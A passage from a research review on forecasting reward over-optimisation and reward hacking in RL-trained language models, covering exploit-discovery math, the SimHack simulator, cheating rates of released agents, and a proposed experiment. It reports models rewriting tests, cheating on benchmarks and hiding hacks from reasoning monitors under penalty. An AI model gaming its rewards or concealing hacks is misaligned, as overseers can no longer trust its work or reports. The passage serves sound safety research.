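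As a first guess, v follows the *Two Clocks* rule for movement per update and is proportional to the learning rate times the square root of the number of rollouts per update. The table uses d* = 10.3, the peak from the example above, and an invented v of 0.05 for the first row.

| Rollouts per update | Learning rate | v | Updates to peak | Rollouts to peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | Original | 0.05 | 206 | 52,700 |
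| 1,024 | Original | 0.10 | 103 | 105,500 |
| 1,024 | Doubled | 0.20 | 52 | 52,700 |

The peak comes at the same KL divergence in all three rows, but after different numbers of updates, and the middle row needs twice as many rollouts to reach it. A developer who enlarged the batch without changing the learning rate might conclude that larger batches protect against over-optimisation, when the KL divergence had only grown more slowly per rollout.

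The guess could fail because noise also changes the policy. Gao and colleagues point out that a change unrelated to the reward can raise the KL divergence without improving either score. Small batches give noisier updates, so more of their divergence may come from such changes, and they may reach a lower gold score at the same d. In that case α and β would depend on the batch size too.

The reward model also affects how far each update moves the policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that when a reward model gives similar scores to all of a policy's answers, the gradient nearly vanishes and the policy stays close to its starting point. A run can then use a lot of compute with little change in KL divergence.

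Equal divergence does not guarantee equal quality either. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes runs that rewarded varied output instead of penalising distance from the original model. At similar divergences, a 2.8-billion-parameter model was severely over-optimised, while models with 1 and 6.9 billion parameters had not collapsed. Within one set-up, however, divergence can be a better guide to quality than the number of updates, as it was for the loss of image quality in Carve3D.

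Researchers disagree about whether a KL penalty improves the curve of gold score against divergence. In Gao and colleagues' runs, the gold score depended only on the divergence reached, so the penalty had the same effect on it as stopping early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to other settings. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* argues that a stronger penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given divergence, though the policy may need more steps to get there. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the penalty measures distance from a reference model that the researchers periodically replace with the current policy. Training for more steps between replacements raised the gold score at a given divergence, so the training recipe can change the curve as well as how quickly a run moves along it.

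### Later tests of the curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted Gao and colleagues' RL formula to methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold score. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d, the square root of that divergence, did about as well. The RL formula and the quadratic in d can differ greatly beyond the peak, even when they have the same peak. At four times the peak's KL divergence, the quadratic predicts no gain, while the RL formula predicts 61% of the peak gain.

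*Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (November 2026) tested forecasts that were fixed before training. The researchers changed the reward model partway through a run and compared the results with a control. Changes that added more KL divergence also led to larger losses of gold reward, with rank correlations of −0.89 in the first set of runs and −0.77 in a replication. KL divergence therefore ranked runs well within each set, but the fitted constants of a model that combined it with features of the answers did not carry over from one set to the other.

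Changes to the reward can also delay the decline. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues trained models for clinical counselling and creative writing. When they used the reward model alone, its score kept rising but results on outside benchmarks eventually fell. They extended useful training by having a language model regularly check for exploited patterns and add penalties for them. For image generators, *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that combining several rewards delays hacking but doesn't prevent it in long runs.

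All the gold-model studies are limited because the gold model only approximates human judgement. In one of Raychev and colleagues' highly rated runs, 94% of the stories at the peak began with the same line. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their curve leaves out the difference between the gold model and what people want. They also consider their policies too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warn that the law may not hold for models that can.

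### Batch size, prompts and the peak

No study up to late 2026 appears to have measured how batch size or prompt set size moves the gold-score peak. Gao and colleagues used one set of PPO settings throughout. Raychev and colleagues used 192 prompts per round with two answers each. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), another study with gold and proxy rewards, lists only one batch size, 64 prompts with eight answers each. The nearest evidence comes from two earlier studies that varied rollouts or prompts but measured quality with ordinary tests.

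Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained a 9-billion-parameter policy with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 answers per prompt. They kept the number of updates equal, so the run with 16 answers used 16 times as many rollouts as the run with one. Going from one answer to four produced most of the improvement. The table gives average percentage scores on five benchmarks, mostly mathematics, science and code. The policy scored 50.7% before RL.

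| Reward model | PPO, 4 answers | PPO, 16 answers | GRPO, 4 answers | GRPO, 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion parameters | 52.3 | 53.0 | 52.0 | 53.1 |
| 32 billion parameters | 53.5 | 53.6 | 53.6 | 53.9 |

With four answers per prompt, using the larger reward model helped more than quadrupling the rollouts did. GRPO moved much further from the original model than PPO did for similar scores, which also suggests that KL divergence can't be compared between algorithms.

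On AlignBench, a test of general helpfulness in Chinese, scores dropped markedly with 16 answers per prompt, and training with the smaller reward model gave better scores. Over-optimisation could explain the drop. With equal numbers of updates and a constant learning rate, a larger batch probably moves the policy further, and the training reward rose faster with more answers. The run with 16 answers may therefore have passed a peak in AlignBench score that the other runs had not reached. Plotting AlignBench scores against KL divergence could test this.

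Hou and colleagues also trained on more than 200,000 prompts. The reward rose steadily, but test scores levelled off early. The model used more prompts by training for longer, so this result shows diminishing returns from longer training with new prompts and doesn't isolate the effect of prompt set size. Larger policies gained less, as in Gao and colleagues' runs. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning tests fell from 4.4% for a policy of 9 billion parameters to 1.9% for one of 200 billion.

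In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) added 5 million prompts to an original 1 million and trained a model of about 25 billion parameters. The overall test score was 37.7 with both the original and the enlarged set. With the enlarged set, the score peaked at about step 3,500 and then declined.

The new prompts seem to have been easy to exploit. A reward model scored each answer against a reference answer, with 0.5 meaning equal quality, and about 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5. Shen and colleagues read the high-scoring answers and found that many were worse than the references and contained patterns that inflated the reward. They then kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores. This selection, together with a schedule that put coding and mathematics first, raised the overall score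 to 38.8.

Keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts gave worse results than keeping 10%. Shen and colleagues conclude that good prompts are scarce. But because they selected prompts from the lowest score upwards, each larger set also contained prompts that were easier to exploit. Training on a random 10% of the new prompts would have shown whether the number of prompts mattered. Carve3D's prompt sets may similarly have gained easier prompts as they grew.

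The type of reward had a clearer effect on when progress stopped. On tasks with automatic checks, test scores improved throughout training, though models can exploit such checks too. When a reward model compared answers with known correct ones, scores improved until about step 2,800. When it compared them with the best of several model-written answers instead, scores improved until about step 2,100 and then fell. In a run with several kinds of reward, scores can therefore peak at different times, and the average may hide the first decline.

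Shen and colleagues argue that a loss of variety in the answers is a second limit on scaling, because entropy declined throughout training. The evidence for this limit is weaker, since their improved method kept entropy higher in creative writing but lowered it in mathematics and coding, where it brought some of the largest gains.

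## Forecasting reward hacking and misalignment from training scale

Gao and colleagues could fit a curve to over-optimisation because a gold model scored every answer. Automatic checks rarely come with a second score like this. A model that rewrites its own tests gets the same reward as one that solves the problem, so the reward curve doesn't show which one happened. To forecast this behaviour, researchers have to separately measure the hacking rate, the share of rollouts that earn their reward in an unintended way, and forecast that.

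No published study appears to fit hacking or misalignment rates against RL compute, batch size or the number of prompts. The closest one uses the details of a run's training recipe to predict when hacking will take over.

### How many rollouts it takes to find an exploit

Suppose that each rollout finds an exploit with probability 1 in 100,000, independently of the others. The chance that N rollouts find it at least once is

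1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^N

| Total rollouts | Chance of at least one find | Expected finds |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 300,000 | 95% | 3 |
| 15,000,000 | Almost 100% | 150 |

A full run in *Two Clocks*, with 98,304 rollouts, would have more than a one-in-three chance of never sampling this exploit. The longest ScaleRL run, with about 15 million rollouts, would sample it about 150 times. A recipe can therefore show no hacking in small tests and still lead to hacking in a large run.

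The update also has to reinforce the exploit. If the exploit is the only rewarded answer in a group of G, its advantage is √(G − 1), which is about 2.6 for a group of 8 and 7.9 for a group of 64. Group size doesn't change how many times the model is expected to find the exploit in a given number of rollouts. But when rollout batches are the same size, each discovery has three times as much weight in the update with groups of 64 as with groups of 8, so larger groups could make hacking start earlier even at equal compute.

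Right answers in the same group reduce this advantage. If k of the G answers earn the reward, each of those k has an advantage of √((G − k) / k). In a group of 8 with four right answers and one exploit, the exploit's advantage is only 0.77. Training therefore reinforces exploits most strongly on hard prompts, where the model rarely gives a right answer.

The illustration assumes a fixed probability, but it changes as the model learns. It rises each time the model finds the hack and is rewarded for it, and training on related skills can raise it too. For example, a model that gets better at writing tests may become more likely to write one that always passes.

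It also treats all prompts alike. Suppose 5 prompts in a set of 5,000 have a loophole. A random subset of 500 prompts contains none of them 59% of the time, and a run on that subset can't learn the exploit. If the subset does contain one, the model sees that prompt ten times as often as it would in the full set. A smaller prompt set therefore makes hacking harder to predict, although the number of times the model finds the exploit, averaged over many subsets, stays the same.

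### Rare exploits and slow starts

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes a low-compute way to study how exploits spread. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote stories about an ancient forest, and a hidden part of the reward increased when a story included one particular word. Each run trained on a different word for 100 steps, with a batch size of 128.

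The last column of the table is a simple forecast that assumes the log-odds of using the word, log(p / (1 − p)), rise by the same amount every step. The runs for "forgotten" and "midnight" both imply a rate of about 0.23 per step, which the forecast applies to the rarer words.

| Word | Starting frequency | Steps to reach 50% | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | Used for the fit |
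| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | Used for the fit |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 24 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 25 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 | 28 |

The rare words took much longer than forecast, though "Tuesday" had reached 47.7% by step 100. Training can't reinforce a word until the model produces it. If the batch size of 128 means 128 answers per step, "Tuesday" at first appeared in fewer than one step in five. Prime Intellect concludes that rarity delays a hack but doesn't prevent it.

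The starting frequencies of the rare words are very uncertain. The published percentages are all multiples of 1/640, which suggests they come from 640 sampled answers. If so, "Tuesday" appeared once, "copper" twice and "ocean" three times. One appearance in 640 is compatible with a true frequency from below 0.01% to almost 0.9%. Some of the forecast error could therefore come from the starting frequencies rather than from the assumption of steady growth.

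EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried to use fewer samples to estimate how often a model produces rare exploits. It steered the model towards exploits and then corrected the results for the steering, but early in training the estimates were too low by orders of magnitude.

Starting frequency is only part of the explanation. In a second set of runs, the hidden word was always "silver" and only the scoring of the visible writing task changed. Hacking reached 50% after 38 steps when the model had to pass every check to get any task reward, which it almost never did. It took 47 or 51 steps when the task was so easy that the model always got full marks, and 58 or 77 when the model could still improve gradually. Prime Intellect suggests that when the model can still learn the task, the task reward also shapes the update, which reduces the hack's influence on it.

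The result for easy tasks may not carry over to code. In these runs, the hidden word earned a bonus on top of the task reward, so once the model had mastered the task, it could increase its reward only by learning to earn the bonus. In many coding environments, a hack and a right answer earn the same reward, so a model that always solves the problem would gain nothing by hacking.

### Predicting onset under a new recipe

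Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) come closest to a forecast in *SimHack*. They predict when reward hacking will begin in recipes they haven't yet run, and define this onset as the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts hack. Their data come from 325 GRPO runs, with more than 19 million rollouts, that trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters on programming problems.

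The coding tasks contain two deliberate loopholes. In the first, the prompt mentions a function called run_tests() without showing it, and a model that writes its own version can pass regardless of what its solution does. In the second, the model can pass by memorising the examples in the prompt. A successful hack receives the same reward as a correct solution.

Their simulator, SimHack, replaces the language model with a table of probabilities. For each prompt, it stores the chances of a correct answer, a hack and anything else. At each step it draws simulated answers for the scheduled prompts, calculates GRPO-style advantages, and shifts the probabilities for every prompt. Without a smoothing term, the shift is

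Δ(next) = Δ + η × (a × Δ + b)

where Δ is the change in log-odds since training began and η is the learning rate relative to the runs used for fitting. The values of a and b depend on the simulated answers and on how strongly each prompt influences the others, which the simulator learns from real runs. One hack can therefore make hacks on other prompts more likely.

For the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model, all using the same recipe. They then used it to predict onset for the larger model under eight recipes, which differed in learning rate, prompt order or rollouts per prompt. The predicted median onset was off by an average of 11.3%. Using five real runs of each recipe to predict another five gave an error of 23.5%, because onset varied so much between repeats. The simulator also ranked the recipes better than the real runs did, with a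 correlation of 0.85 compared with 0.67.

Both methods have an error of exactly zero on one of the eight recipes, the run with the lower learning rate, which reduces their average errors. The zeros probably arise because hacking never reached 50% in that run and the study sets onset to the last step in such cases. Without that run, the average error is 12.9% for the simulator and 26.9% for the other method, so the simulator is still more accurate.

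Deng and colleagues also found that more rollouts per prompt can bring onset forward, measured in steps, as the advantage calculation suggests. But every run in that comparison used 16 prompts per step, so going from 16 to 64 rollouts per prompt also made the batch four times as large. Unless onset came in less than a quarter as many steps, the runs with larger groups needed at least as many rollouts in total to reach it. The comparison therefore can't show whether group size matters at equal compute.

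Prompt order also affected when hacking began. Training on easy problems first led to earlier onset than many other orders did, possibly because honest successes became rare once only hard problems remained. Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose four prompt orders, and real runs with these orders reached onset 96.6% later on average than runs with four standard ones. One of the standard orders deliberately put the prompts most prone to hacking first, so the gain over a random order may be smaller.

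In this study, a higher starting rate of hacking did not always mean an earlier onset. This doesn't contradict the results for hidden words, where only the word changed and the model and recipe stayed the same.

SimHack requires starting probabilities measured before training, so the team sampled 1,024 answers to each of 992 problems, about a million in total. An average run of the larger model took 193 steps, or about 49,000 rollouts at the standard batch size. The initial sampling took about 20 times as many rollouts as one run, but it involved no weight updates, and the team used it for every recipe tested. Even this sample would usually miss an exploit that appears once in 10,000 answers to a particular prompt.

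All the forecasts also concern the same pool of prompts, with loopholes that the researchers had planted and could detect. The forecasts show that a known kind of hacking can be predictable when the training recipe changes, but the simulator cannot predict an exploit outside its categories.

### Forecasts from smaller models

Developers could also try to extrapolate from small models to large ones. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained four sizes of Qwen3-VL, a model that reads images and text. The models had to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. The "outcome-only" reward scored the form of the answer and strongly favoured refusals. The "answer-aware" reward also looked for keywords from a reference answer. A much larger model then judged what share of the answers were hacks.

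The last row of the table is a forecast for the largest model, from a power law fitted to the three smaller ones.

| Model size | Hacking rate, outcome-only | Hacking rate, answer-aware |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% |
| 32 billion, forecast | 9.0% | 7.9% |

The hacking rate fell with model size and with the better reward, but it fell much less at the largest size than the smaller models suggested. With the outcome-only reward, the forecast from the smaller models was half the true rate. Three points are very few for a fit, although a developer with a limited budget might have no more. The study varied model size but not training length, so it can't show how hacking changes with RL compute.

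More elaborate rewards did not always reduce hacking. When Yao and colleagues added a check for keywords describing the image, hacking rose by 2 to 3 percentage points at every size, because a model could mention objects without using the image.

Results from small models can also mislead a developer about which algorithm to use. One stress test gave a high reward for one exact refusal phrase and a negative reward for everything else. At 2 billion parameters, DAPO's hacking rate was 67.2%, well above GRPO's range of 48–53%. At 8 billion parameters, DAPO's rate was 45.5%, the lowest of the three algorithms tested.

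Other studies found more hacking in more capable models. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* reports that exploits became more frequent as capability increased in four games with planted loopholes. The findings may differ because finding a hidden loophole can take much more skill than refusing everything.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* that the change can also be sudden. They trained agents on nine flawed rewards in simulations of traffic, a COVID outbreak and blood-sugar control, and in an Atari game. As the agents' networks grew, true performance fell for five of the nine rewards, and for four of those it fell sharply once the networks reached a certain size.

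In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled cars joining a motorway. It was meant to keep journeys short but was rewarded for high average speed. Small networks learned to merge with little disruption. Larger ones stopped the joining cars altogether, which kept the many cars already on the motorway moving fast. Nothing in the smaller networks' driving suggested this would happen. Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating visible trends can't catch every case of reward hacking.

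### Rates in released models

Hacking rates vary widely among released models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In December 2026, rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Two models from the Gemini 4 family, Neon and Hydrogen, scored 8.0% and 18.6%.

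The models differ in size, training data, rewards and safety training as well as in RL compute, so the ranking can't isolate the effect of any one of these. It does show that training a highly capable model doesn't inevitably produce a high hacking rate.

The measured rate also depends on the task and on how carefully someone checks. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 attempted to hack about 80% of the time on an early version of one benchmark. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 22 models on cybersecurity tasks and found cheating in 37.1% of passing attempts, or about 15% of all attempts. The US standards agency NIST had earlier found cheating in 0.3% of logs from the same benchmark, Cybench. The two audits covered different models, and NIST warns that its figures count what its tool detected, not how often cheating occurred.

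A change of audit could look like a fiftyfold change in behaviour, so anyone fitting a curve to hacking rates would have to apply the same audit to every checkpoint.

### From hacking to broader misalignment

Forecasting misalignment takes a second step after forecasting reward hacking, because a model can exploit its tests without behaving badly elsewhere. Deng and colleagues cite an August 2026 Anthropic study, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, as evidence that hacking in training may generalise to harmful actions after deployment. A developer would need to know how the amount of harm varies with the amount of hacking, and no fitted curve for that seems to exist either.

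The relation between training scale and reward hacking or misalignment probably differs between models. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes tests with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. RL produced less hacking in Qwen3 models than the researchers expected. When they fine-tuned models on examples of hacking, the GPT-OSS family generalised the hacking to other coding problems much more readily than Qwen3 did. Two runs with the same hacking rate could therefore produce models that behave differently on other tasks.

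RL compute may also be the wrong variable to forecast from. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that most safety-relevant properties of Gemini seem to come from pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, not from RL. They caution that this may not apply to other model families or to future versions of Gemini. Where it does hold, a curve fitted to RL compute would leave out most of what determines these properties.

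### Should hacking rates extrapolate?

A rise in hacking that looks sudden on an ordinary chart may follow a straight line from the beginning on a log-odds scale, in which case it could be extrapolated. Suppose the log-odds of a hack rise by 0.23 per step, as they did for the two common words. A hack that starts at 0.1% then reaches 1% after 10 steps and 50% after another 20. Khatri and colleagues evaluated their models every 100 updates, which would miss the whole rise. A checkpoint every five steps would record it in time to act.

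Frequent checkpoints help only if the hacking rate is high enough to measure. If the true rate is 0.1%, a sample of 1,000 answers has a 37% chance of containing no hacks. The rare words also didn't follow the straight line that fitted the common ones, so a forecast from good early measurements might still give the wrong date.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues accurately forecast mathematics scores over short ranges, which is somewhat encouraging for forecasting reward hacking. But those scores had been rising since the start of training, whereas a hack may not have appeared by the end of the fitted range.

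Thresholds are a serious objection to forecasting from training scale. Pan and colleagues found sharp changes in behaviour, as did Zheng and colleagues, whose Craftax agents switched from fighting to exploring. However, Pan and colleagues compared separately trained networks of different sizes, so their results don't show a jump within a single run. Measurements at more sizes might also have revealed a gradual change, although small models would show no sign of a strategy that none of them can carry out.

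Larger runs also tend to add new tasks and tools, which bring new loopholes. The wording of instructions can affect hacking too. In the cybersecurity tests, stricter instructions cut attempts to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%. In Prime Intellect's runs, the 1-billion-parameter model began hacking at step 51 instead of step 64 when told that it could optimise for any scoring pattern. The 3-billion-parameter model did not hack within 100 steps when given the same instruction, but began at step 66 without it.

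A developer can answer this objection by limiting the forecast to a fixed environment, as Deng and colleagues did. Such a forecast is still useful for choosing between recipes or deciding whether to extend a run, but it becomes invalid once someone adds a new set of tasks.

Training can also distort measurements of reward hacking. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), a small experimental run in which a penalty affected what the model wrote in its reasoning. Signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

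If there had been 100 hacks at the start and their number had risen by the same 26%, unmentioned hacks would have gone from 11 to 46, and mentioned ones from 89 to 80. A forecaster who counted hacking-related terms would have seen a steep decline and predicted a safer model.

Keeping a measure of hacking out of the reward prevents training from distorting it. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model discussed hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. Counting hacks in the solutions is also safer than counting words in the reasoning, although a reward that penalises only detectable hacks could distort that count too.

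### An experiment that would test a forecast

A direct test would use one model, one recipe and one pool of coding problems, some with loopholes that the researchers know about. The table shows a possible design with five repeats of every setting. The learning rate follows the square-root rule, and each repeat draws its own random set of prompts.

| Part | Rollout batch | Prompts in set (D) | Rollouts per prompt (G) | Total rollouts per run | Passes |
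|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main grid, nine settings | 256, 1,024 or 4,096 | 500, 2,000 or 8,000 | 16 | 262,144 | 33, 8 or 2 |
| Group-size comparison | 1,024 | 2,000 | 8 or 64 | 262,144 | 16 or 2 |
| Large run | 4,096 | 8,000 | 16 | 2,621,440 | 20 |

The design uses about 28 million rollouts, compared with 19 million in Deng and colleagues' data. The large run has ten times the compute of the others, but its 20 passes are within the range the main grid covers, so repetition alone would be unlikely to explain a failed forecast. The group-size comparison keeps the batch and the total rollouts fixed to test whether a larger advantage for each find makes onset earlier.

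The researchers would measure the hacking rate at every doubling of compute from 16,384 rollouts, auditing 10,000 answers each time. At a true rate of 1%, the standard error would be 0.1 percentage points. They would use the same audit throughout, and its results would never affect the reward. People would check a sample of the audit's decisions at each budget, in case the model starts using a hack that the audit doesn't recognise.

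Before starting the large run, the team would publish its fitted curve, with an 80% range for the final hacking rate and another for the number of rollouts before hacking begins. It would also publish two simple forecasts for comparison, one assuming that the hacking rate stays at its last measured value and the other using only the rate before training. The curve is worth using only if it predicts the results better than both.

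A wrong forecast would also be informative. If the hack that dominates the large run never appeared in the smaller ones, the problem is discovery, and a different curve would not have helped. If it did appear, the researchers could look for a better curve. They could also test the saved checkpoints for deception or sabotage outside coding. If they forecast those results separately, the same runs would show whether misalignment rises along with hacking, rises later or doesn't rise at all.
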